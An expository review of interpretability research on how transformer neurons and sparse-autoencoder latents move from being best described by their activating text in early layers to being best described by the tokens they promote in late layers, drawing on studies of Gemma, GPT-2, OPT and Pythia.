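# How features shift from input-tuned to output-tuned across the layers of a transformer

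## Neurons, dictionary latents and two ways of explaining them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, passes text through a stack of layers. The small components of the early layers are usually easiest to explain by the text that activates them, while many in the late layers are easier to explain by the words they make the model more or less likely to produce next.

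*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two components from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight Google model with 26 layers. One, in layer 8, activates strongly on the word "primary". The researchers amplified it while the model continued a sentence that began "She saw". Mild amplification had no visible effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other component is in layer 22. When the researchers amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess", and under stronger amplification it wrote only "hair". Arad and colleagues devised an input score and an output score for such components. The "primary" component has a high input score and an output score close to zero, and the "hair" component is the reverse.

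### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector for each token of the text. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ makes two additions:

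$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, which keeps its scale steady.

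After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every block only adds to the stream and the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum of contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP. The sum is exact only if we treat the last normalisation step as a fixed rescaling, because in the running model that step depends on the whole vector. Under this assumption, we can ask how much any one component adds to the score of any one token.

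### Neurons and dictionary latents

An MLP consists of neurons, several thousand per layer in most models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the block as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that the network applies to each number separately. For a single neuron $j$ this comes to three things: an input vector $w_{\text{in}}^j$, the nonlinearity, and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}^j$. The neuron's activation is

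$$n_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^j \cdot x + b_{\text{in}}^j)$$

and the neuron adds $n_j\,w_{\text{out}}^j$ to the residual stream. The input vector works as a pattern detector. The better the current state of the stream lines up with it, the larger the activation. The output vector is always the same, and the activation only sets how much of it goes in. In the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is the GeLU function, which passes large positive values almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero.

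Neurons make awkward objects of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in, so that features must share neurons. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the features apart again. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

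$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to match the original vector $x$ while keeping most entries of $a$ at zero. Each entry of $a$ is a dictionary latent, which many papers call a feature. The "primary" and "hair" components are latents of this kind. The numbers give an idea of the sparsity. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a widely used set of autoencoders for it has about 16,000 latents per layer. For layer 13, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such latents, lists an autoencoder in which on average 84 of them are active at a time, or about half a percent. (A transcoder is a close relative, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input; its components are dictionary latents too.)

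A latent, like a neuron, has an input side and an output side. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, define it as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes into it, and they point out that either side may be interpretable without the other. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, call the two vectors key and value, terms that other researchers had already applied to neurons. A neuron, however, is part of the model and adds something new to the stream, whereas a latent of a residual-stream autoencoder describes something that is already there, and what it "writes" is its share of the reconstruction. To test what such a latent does, researchers have to change its activation, put the altered reconstruction back into the model and let the remaining layers run.

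### Explaining a unit by its inputs or by its outputs

The older and more common way to explain a unit, whether a neuron or a latent, starts from the text that activates it. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the unit's activation at every token, and look for what the passages with the highest activations have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this for the neurons of GPT-2 by giving the passages to GPT-4 and asking it for a description. They then scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to dictionary latents.

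The other explanation needs no corpus. One multiplies the unit's output vector $v$ by the unembedding, after applying the model's final normalisation:

$$\ell(v) = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LN}(v)$$

The result has one number per vocabulary token. The unit promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. This is an application of the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that was first used to examine the residual stream. It applied the final normalisation and unembedding to the vector at a middle layer, as if no layers remained, to see which next token scored highest. Applied to a weight vector instead, it estimates the unit's logit effect, the change the unit makes to the token scores.

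Ignoring normalisation, if a unit's output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector for "hair" and 0 with the one for "table", then at an activation of 4 the unit adds 2 to the logit of "hair" and nothing to that of "table". This multiplies the odds of "hair" against "table" by about 7. At an activation of 8, the unit adds 4 to the logit of "hair". As Lee and colleagues note, the activation scales all the contributions by the same factor without changing their ranking, so the same list of tokens applies in every context where the unit is active.

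The list captures only the unit's direct effect on the logits. It leaves out how later layers read and respond to what the unit has written. For example, the top logit-lens tokens for the "primary" latent are various spellings of "primary", but the model produced "school" when the latent was strongly amplified. Presumably the later layers responded to the amplified latent as if the word "primary" had just occurred, and predicted what tends to follow it. An early unit has more layers above it than a late one, which is one reason the logit lens is less reliable early in the network.

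One can avoid the shortcut by measuring the output side directly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, fixed a unit's activation at a high value on 32 random snippets of text and averaged the change in every token's logit. Liu and Deng did the opposite and set a latent to zero. They also used a weight-based shortcut for the input side, multiplying the encoder vector by the embedding matrix to see which tokens would line up with it on entering the model. Either side of a unit can therefore be studied through data or weights, and the customary pairing (texts for the input side, weights for the output side) is mostly a matter of convenience.

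Reading a unit through the unembedding takes a single matrix multiplication, while collecting activating text for every unit of a large model takes a lot of computation. Some latents also never activate on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these "dead" latents made up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 autoencoders. The output-side tokens can help find inputs that activate dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these tokens to build prompts that activated 62% of the dead residual-stream latents in their sample, but only 9% of the dead MLP latents.

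### Input-tuned and output-tuned units

Something activates every unit, and when active the unit changes the stream and, in most cases, the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on text about business and finance, especially competition, and promotes words to do with war. Only the two facts together describe the unit well, as one that promotes "war" where the subject is a trade war or a bidding war.

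A unit is input-tuned if the text that activates it gives a shorter and more accurate description of it than the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and output-tuned if the reverse is true. These labels are judgements about descriptions, and they come in degrees. The "primary" latent affects the output, but "active on the word *primary*" covers nearly everything one would want to know about it. For the "hair" latent, "promotes *hair*" is a much shorter description than a list of its activating contexts, which would be long and varied.

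A unit may well be both input-tuned and output-tuned. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream, and compared by hand the description of what activates each latent with the description of what it promotes. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects and together gave a fuller account, as with a layer-19 latent that activates on political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. For another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept in the activating text, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. The researchers included only latents whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests, so 41% is probably an overestimate for latents in general.

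A unit may also fit neither description. Liu and Deng describe how a latent can change what the next layer's attention heads look for, or make them attend more to its own position, without corresponding to any recognisable input or output token. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports another case. One of its tasks shows Gemma-2-2B a string of random words, repeats part of it, and asks for the word that came next the first time. A latent that supports this copying has no fixed set of tokens to promote, since the right answer changes with every prompt. When Hoang and colleagues removed latents that were regularly active in tasks of this sort, the resulting changes to the logits were mostly diffuse, with no common direction. The evidence is narrow (a single layer near the middle of one model, with only four or five latents per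 autoencoder for the copying task), but it shows that a unit can have a definite function that no list of tokens describes.

### What an automated labeller sees

The distinction matters in practice because language models now write most descriptions of units, usually from activating text alone. That text is the right evidence for an input-tuned unit, but it may be nearly useless for an output-tuned one like the "hair" latent. The labelling model would receive the words leading up to a possible "hair", perhaps "combed her" or "long blond", and could reasonably describe the latent as related to pronouns or adjectives.

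Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions of a unit capture its effect on the model's output. They gave a judge model one description and three sets of generated text, only one of which was produced by amplifying that unit, and asked it to pick the match. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For latents from Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge picked the right set in 49% of cases with descriptions written from activating text and 57% with descriptions written from the logit lens. The gap is not very large, but it is an average over all layers, and the logit-lens descriptions did worst on this test in the early layers. When the test was instead to predict which sentences would activate the unit, descriptions written from activating text did better than those from the logit lens. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence did best overall.

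Other results suggest the same thing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) separates the claim that a neuron encodes a concept from the claim that the model uses it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the paper found that neurons labelled by Bills and colleagues lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues did their work, reported in 2023 that their labelling method did poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". That would fit a method that looks at late neurons' inputs when their outputs would explain more, though late neurons might also be harder to describe by either inputs or outputs.

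Some labelling models have begun to receive a latent's logit effects as well as its tokens and activations. Neuronpedia shows three labels for a latent in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. A model given only tokens and activations produced "words beginning with specific letter combinations or sounds". Models also given the logit effects produced the other two, "Two or three letter word beginnings", which is crisper, and "clins, splurges, PlGF, class, names", which is just a string of examples.

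## What the architecture fixes at the first and last layers

Some difference between early and late units follows from the structure of a transformer, regardless of what the model has learned. The first layer receives only tokens, and the last layer can influence only the next-token scores.

### The input boundary

The residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of that position's token. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position in the text. A dictionary latent trained on this starting vector can therefore depend only on the token and, in those models, its position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the stream at this point as containing almost nothing beyond the token's identity.

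Neurons in the first MLP receive slightly more information, because an attention block comes before them. That block can draw on tokens from much earlier in the text, but it can only provide a weighted sum of linearly transformed token vectors, since no earlier layer has processed those tokens. A first-layer neuron could therefore detect "York" after "New", but it could respond to sarcasm only to the extent that a blend of individual words reveals it.

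A unit that depends only on the current token can be active on more than one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched six models for latents whose strongest activations come mostly from a single word. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of these latents were in layer 0, before attention has moved any information between positions. But the whole model had only 364 of them, while layer 0 alone has 24,576 latents. Much of the shortfall comes from requiring the token to be a complete word. Without that requirement, the count was 4,227. The other latents in layer 0 presumably respond to groups of tokens or to positions in the text, or prefer one token less sharply than the test requires.

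### The output boundary

The output of an MLP neuron in the last layer passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it changes the next-token scores at its own position. No attention block remains to carry it to other positions, so the neuron can affect later text only by changing which token the model outputs next.

A unit in an earlier layer can affect the output directly or through later components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these two routes using definitions from the study of causality. A unit's total effect is the change in the logits when one changes its activation and lets all the later layers recompute. (The Jacobian lens, covered in a later section, estimates an average of this effect over many contexts.) The unit's direct effect is the change in the logits when one changes its activation but holds every other component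 at its original output. Its indirect effect is the effect it has through later components.

The direct effect has a simple formula. Many recent models use a normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square $\sigma$ and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, here collected in a diagonal matrix $G$. The logits are then

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x^L)}\,W_U^{\top} G\,x^L$$

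where $x^L$ is the final vector of the residual stream. If we again treat the normalisation as a fixed rescaling, by holding $\sigma(x^L)$ constant, the direct effect of neuron $j$ is

$$\text{DE}_j = \frac{n_j}{\sigma(x^L)}\,W_U^{\top} G\,w_{\text{out}}^j$$

This direct effect is the logit-lens reading of the neuron's output vector, multiplied by a number that depends on the context. In the last layer, no later components need recomputing, so the direct effect equals the total effect, apart from any change in $\sigma$. For most neurons that change should matter little, though a few "entropy neurons" act mainly through it.

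### A small example

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and ignore normalisation. The unembedding vector for "primary" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the one for "school" is $(0, 1, 0)$. Neither token's score depends directly on the third dimension.

An early unit has the output vector $(0.1, 0, 1)$ and an activation of 2, so it adds $(0.2, 0, 2)$ to the stream. This directly raises the logit of "primary" by 0.2 and leaves the logit of "school" unchanged. Suppose that a neuron in a later layer has the input vector $(0, 0, 1)$, a bias of $-0.5$ and the output vector $(0, 2, 0)$, and that its nonlinearity turns negative values into zero. If nothing else has written to the third dimension, the early unit raises this neuron's activation from 0 to $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and the neuron adds 3 to the logit of "school".

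| Effect of the early unit | "primary" | "school" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.2 | 0 |
| Indirect, through the later neuron | 0 | +3 |
| Total | +0.2 | +3 |

The logit lens would rank "primary" first for this unit, but the unit multiplies the odds of "school" against "primary" by about 16. If the same unit were in the last layer, there would be no later neuron, so the first row of the table would be its whole effect.

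### The two effects in real models

The example shows only that the direct effect can be a small part of the total effect. The architecture doesn't force it to be small for early units, because what they add stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention and MLP blocks rather than single units and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. Early blocks had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while very late blocks had little effect beyond the direct one.

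In the layers in between, the total effect of removing a block on the top answer was often unexpectedly smaller than the block's direct effect, because later blocks made up for part of the loss. Around the middle of the model, they restored roughly 70% of it. A small total effect therefore doesn't show that a component contributed little while the model was intact.

Cho and colleagues matched each latent they studied to one token, removed the latent wherever it was active, and recorded how far the token's logit fell. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With another set, it was 0.006 and 0.182. The difference between early and late layers probably doesn't come from the direction of the latents' output vectors, because Cho and colleagues chose latents at every depth for their similarity to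 a token's embedding, and Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

Scale is a more likely reason. Csordás, Manning and Potts observed in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) that the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B grows rapidly from layer to layer. The final normalisation divides every contribution by the size of the final vector, so an addition that was large relative to the early stream may be small relative to the final one.

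Cho and colleagues also found that removing early latents disturbed the layers after them 7 or 16 times as much as removing late latents did, depending on the autoencoders. This figure is a total over all the later layers, and a layer in the first quarter has about eight times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. The number of later layers could therefore account for much of the difference.

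Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that the strength of a latent's direct push on the logits predicts its total effect less well in late layers than in earlier ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if late units act mostly by the direct route. For 300 latents at each of four depths in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.36 at layer 5, 0.34 at layer 12, 0.03 at layer 19 and 0.15 at layer 24. Noël ruled out the possibility that the effects varied less in late layers, and leaves the result unexplained. The measure of direct push covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens so improbable that a change in their logits hardly matters, but it's not obvious why this would weaken the correlation more in late layers.

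### The one-layer model

In a one-layer model, the same neurons belong to both the first and the last layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied such a model in *Softmax Linear Units*, using an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. One neuron appears to be active precisely on base64, an encoding that writes binary data as a jumble of letters and digits. Multiplying its output vector by the unembedding shows that the neuron raises the scores of tokens typical of random mixed-case strings and lowers those of common English words.

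Together these facts amount to a rule: in base64 text, expect more base64. Apart from the normalisation, the rule covers everything the neuron does. (This holds only for the MLP neurons. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, an attention head in a one-layer model still has an indirect route to the logits, through the MLP.)

The base64 neuron is both input-tuned and output-tuned, and neither description is clearly better. So being close to the input does not by itself make a unit hard to describe by its output. In a deeper model, a first-layer neuron is harder to describe by its output because other layers come between it and the logits. A last-layer neuron can likewise be harder to describe by its input, because many layers may come between it and the tokens.

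The architecture limits how complicated a first-layer unit's input can be, but in the last layer it limits only the route by which a unit acts, and the resulting changes to the logits may still follow no pattern. In a transformer with random weights, every last-layer neuron would act directly on the logits, and its list of promoted tokens would be gibberish. Training makes it likely that a last-layer unit helps predict the next token, since no other error signal reaches it, but a person may not be able to tell the unit's purpose from a list of tokens.

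### Units that serve later positions

Below the last layer, a unit may have a purpose unrelated to the next token, because the vector at each position feeds both the prediction made there and attention at later positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) uses a toy task to show how this can lead a model to learn something of no immediate use. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. To do well, a model should mark which tokens come right after an "A" during the first half, although this cannot help it predict the next token, which is random. Ordinary two-layer models learned to do this. When the researchers blocked the error signal from later predictions to earlier positions, the models could not learn the task.

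It is less clear how often this happens in real language models. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why a position might hold information that later ones use. In "pre-caching", the model computes the information purely for later use, while in "breadcrumbs", information that helps with the next token also happens to help later. When they blocked the error signal in the same way, they found clear pre-caching in an artificial task, but their results on ordinary text were closer to breadcrumbs, with more pre-caching in larger models. Rofin and colleagues found that the same restriction substantially raised the loss of very small models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29, though these models still represented parts of speech about as well. If breadcrumbs are the usual case, most middle units should have some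 effect on the next-token prediction, even when later positions also use them.

This second role must disappear by the last layer, and in practice it seems to fade well before that. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked models for the capital of Italy and replaced the internal vector for "Italy" with the one for "France". The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in lower layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was in the top third, presumably because the information about Italy had already reached later positions. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions only, on ten maths problems, and found that most layers in the second half barely affected the computations at later positions.

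Noël gives figures for individual latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect of removing a latent on the prediction three tokens later, as a share of its effect at its own position, was as follows:

| Layer | Layers remaining | Effect three tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 38% |
| 12 | 13 | 36% |
| 19 | 6 | 8% |
| 24 | 1 | 2% |

The share hardly changes between layers 5 and 12, then falls steeply. Noël had fixed in advance a formula that tied the share to the number of remaining layers, but it failed at both ends. Four data points are too few to locate a turning point, and the share would also fall if late latents had larger effects at their own positions. Still, the number of remaining layers doesn't seem to determine how much a latent contributes to later positions.

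### What counts as a finding

The architecture alone ensures that the first units depend on little more than raw tokens and that the last ones affect only the next-token scores, so the natural null hypothesis is not that early and late units are alike. A 26-layer model could meet both conditions with 25 layers of input-tuned units followed by one layer of output-tuned units, or with a steady shift from the first layer to the last. Experiments can show where the change happens, how sharp it is, and which units take part in it.

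## What neurons respond to at each depth

One way to look for the shift is to collect the text that activates each neuron and compare the collections across layers. Researchers have done this since 2020. The results up to 2024 are dated because they come from models that are small or old by current standards, but later work still uses their categories.

### Shallow patterns and topics

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its input vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next.

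The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer and ran the model on every beginning of every sentence in its training data. ("I love dogs" has three beginnings: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 beginnings with the highest activations and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared. The student then labeled each pattern "shallow" (such as a recurring phrase) or "semantic" (a recurring topic).

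The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and the examples often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 1 was active on text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 on text about television shows.

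Only one person annotated each neuron, and the line between shallow and semantic is partly subjective. For example, a layer-13 neuron that is active partway through a time range, as in "between 3 pm and 7", counted as semantic. But Geva and colleagues also tested 1,600 neurons without annotators, by deleting the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, and this effect was weaker in the upper layers. So late neurons seem to depend less on the current token.

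The researchers also checked whether the top logit-lens token of each neuron's output vector matched the token that came next in the neuron's top example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the rate rose quickly to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% or so expected by chance. Some neurons matched far more often. For one in layer 15, the top token is "part", which came next in 92% of its top 50 examples, including one that breaks off after "owing in large".

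The students read each example only up to the point where the neuron was active, so they did not see the next token. Neither "shallow" nor "semantic" fits a pattern such as "the next word is *part*". Some late neurons whose patterns they labelled semantic may therefore have been output-tuned.

### Joining words and splitting them again

Elhage and colleagues looked at larger models as well as the one-layer model with the base64 neuron described in the previous section. Their 2022 paper includes a blinded experiment and an informal survey, but only the survey is about depth.

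The experiment compared models that use a new activation function with ordinary ones. For each neuron, one of the researchers spent a minute or two reading about 20 snippets of text, without knowing which model the neuron came from, and judged it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. Across 600 neurons from models of 1 to 64 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%, except in the largest model, where it rose only from 33% to 42%. These figures are for whole models, so they don't show how early and late layers differ.

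Elhage and colleagues said in a later note on the paper that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron's top examples show only whether it has a single meaning when strongly active, and it may respond to other things at lower activations.

For the survey, the researchers browsed models of 16 to 64 layers, all with the new activation function, and described the interesting neurons they found. They did not try to be systematic or to compare these models with ordinary ones, and they called their findings "very preliminary".

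Many early neurons seemed to undo the work of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One was active on "ing" where it completes "Trending". Others separated uses of the same token. Three neurons were active on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of them was active on the English word. Middle neurons were more abstract, such as one for numbers that count people and not other things. Late neurons often turned words back into tokens. One in the last layer was active on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helped the model write "stragglers" as the tokens "st", "rag" and "glers". Another was active on "n" and raised the score of "app", for "nappies".

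The "st" neuron's output makes its role clear, but it would seem out of place in the last layer if we looked only at the text that activates it. Its examples all end in the same token. Geva and colleagues would have called this a shallow pattern, and they found such patterns mostly in lower layers. A late neuron can thus have a very simple trigger and still be easier to explain by what it promotes.

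### Neurons for one token and neurons for many

Early neurons are harder to describe than the "die" examples suggest. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from Pythia, an open research family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from only one or a few neurons, whether a text had a certain property.

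For two-word phrases such as "social security", many early neurons were active on the phrase and inactive when either word appeared in another pair. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model can still recover the phrase by combining these neurons. In one layer, three of them respond to "social security" but otherwise to different things, and the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

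A neuron's top examples can make it look more specialised than it is. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to many unrelated phrases, but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words that start with "Schönhe".

Neurons that respond to properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or in the programming language Go, were mostly in the middle layers, and each seemed to have a single meaning. In a test of this, fixing one French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

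Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked instead for neurons with very narrow triggers. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The activation function in these models sets every negative value to exactly zero, so a neuron is either active or not. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions:

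- At most five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
- It is active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurs.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens, so the layers together cover over 10,000 tokens, although no single layer covers more than about 1,500.

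This can be reconciled with the Pythia results. Detectors make up only around 0.2% of the largest OPT model's roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons, and smaller models have fewer detectors, so most early neurons could still respond to many things. The researchers also concentrated their search on the lower half of each model, so we can't tell from their counts how rare such detectors are in the upper half.

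The halves differ more clearly in how many neurons are used at all. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, many neurons in the first half never activated, including over 70% of those in some layers of the largest model, while almost all neurons in the second half activated at least once. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have neurons to spare because they handle a fairly small set of simple patterns, while later layers have to represent many more concepts with the neurons available. Some of the "dead" neurons may also respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

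Unlike the other models, the 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are not narrowly tuned. It is also the only one that normalises the vector after each block instead of before, so this design choice may have a large effect on how early neurons behave.

More than 80% of the detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens they detect. A detector for "school" in layer 10, for example, promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", which could plausibly come next, but suppresses "school" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token from the residual stream as it builds up a prediction of the next one. This makes sense in OPT because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so lowering the score of "school" also subtracts some of the vector that put "school" into the stream. But the evidence comes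 from the logit lens, which is less reliable in early layers, and not from switching the neurons off.

The "school" detector is clearly input-tuned, but like the base64 neuron it also has a readable output.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neurons in these studies were accidents of one training run by comparing five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded the activations of all 98,304 neurons in each copy on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they then searched the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it.

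With so many candidates, some will correlate fairly well even if single neurons have no special meaning. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. A neuron's excess correlation is the gap between the two results, averaged over the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

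Here $M$ is the set of the other four models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the same correlation after mixing. If neuron $i$ has an average best correlation of 0.8 with real neurons and 0.2 with mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

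Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.2%. A neuron's closest match in another copy also tended to be at a similar depth, which suggests that different depths have different functions.

The researchers then sorted the universal neurons into families. They wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token in the text for some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains. Four families have a fairly clear definition. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and the count starts at 0:

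| Family | What the activation depends on | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token | Mostly the first two layers |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous token | The token just before the current one | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and the like | Throughout |

Unigram neurons were the most common. Some respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron of this kind. The position neurons resemble some that Voita and colleagues found in OPT. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each activate in regular bands of positions, staggered so that together they cover the whole text. These neurons are input-tuned, but they respond to position rather than to particular words.

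A large group of semantic neurons respond to topics or kinds of text, such as places in Canada or Japan, or anything not in English. Automatic tests for topics are hard to write, so the researchers probably missed many of these neurons.

The order of the families fits the idea that neurons start from the current token and gradually take in more context, though syntax neurons are an exception. The families also cover only universal neurons, meaning those that recur across runs, and nearly 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium do not. In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons were prediction neurons or closely related types, which the researchers identified by their output weights.

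In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. Using a similar test, they found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 training steps to 5.7% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. This figure was over 90% in the last two of the 12 layers and lowest around layers 2 to 5, possibly because the layers at both ends of the network must handle tokens, which are the same in every run, while the layers between them are less constrained.

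Nandan and colleagues also removed universal neurons one layer at a time, and removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect on the output. Every later layer depends on what these neurons write, so the large effect doesn't show that they are output-tuned. The first layer may also have had more universal neurons to remove. The researchers also report that removing all the non-universal neurons barely changed the model's predictions, which is hard to take at face value because these are about 94% of the model's neurons.

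### Context in the first layer

Some early neurons respond to more than tokens and short phrases. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to the general character of a text.

Gibson started from six first-layer attention heads that spread their attention broadly over the preceding text and depend only weakly on what the tokens are. An attention head divides its weights by a total so that they add up to one. For these heads, the total is fairly stable from one text to another, so Gibson measured it once on a single "calibration" text and then treated it as fixed. Each surrounding token $x_i$ then adds its own separate amount to the input of neuron $j$:

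$$\text{context}_j \approx \sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

The weight $p_i$ depends on the token's position, and $c_j(x_i)$ follows from the model's weights, so one can list the tokens that push a neuron up or down without running the model on a large corpus. For neuron 704, "favour", "London" and "NHS" push it up, while "color", "Texas" and "gotten" push it down. It is active on Commonwealth English but was not active on the calibration text. Other neurons respond to religious text, astronomy or code.

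On 1,000 other texts, the estimates had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' actual contributions. They were too low for the Bible, where very common words such as "the" appear at unusual rates. Gibson set the current token to "the" throughout, so the method isolates the influence of the surrounding text. In normal use, the current token could matter just as much to whether the neuron is active.

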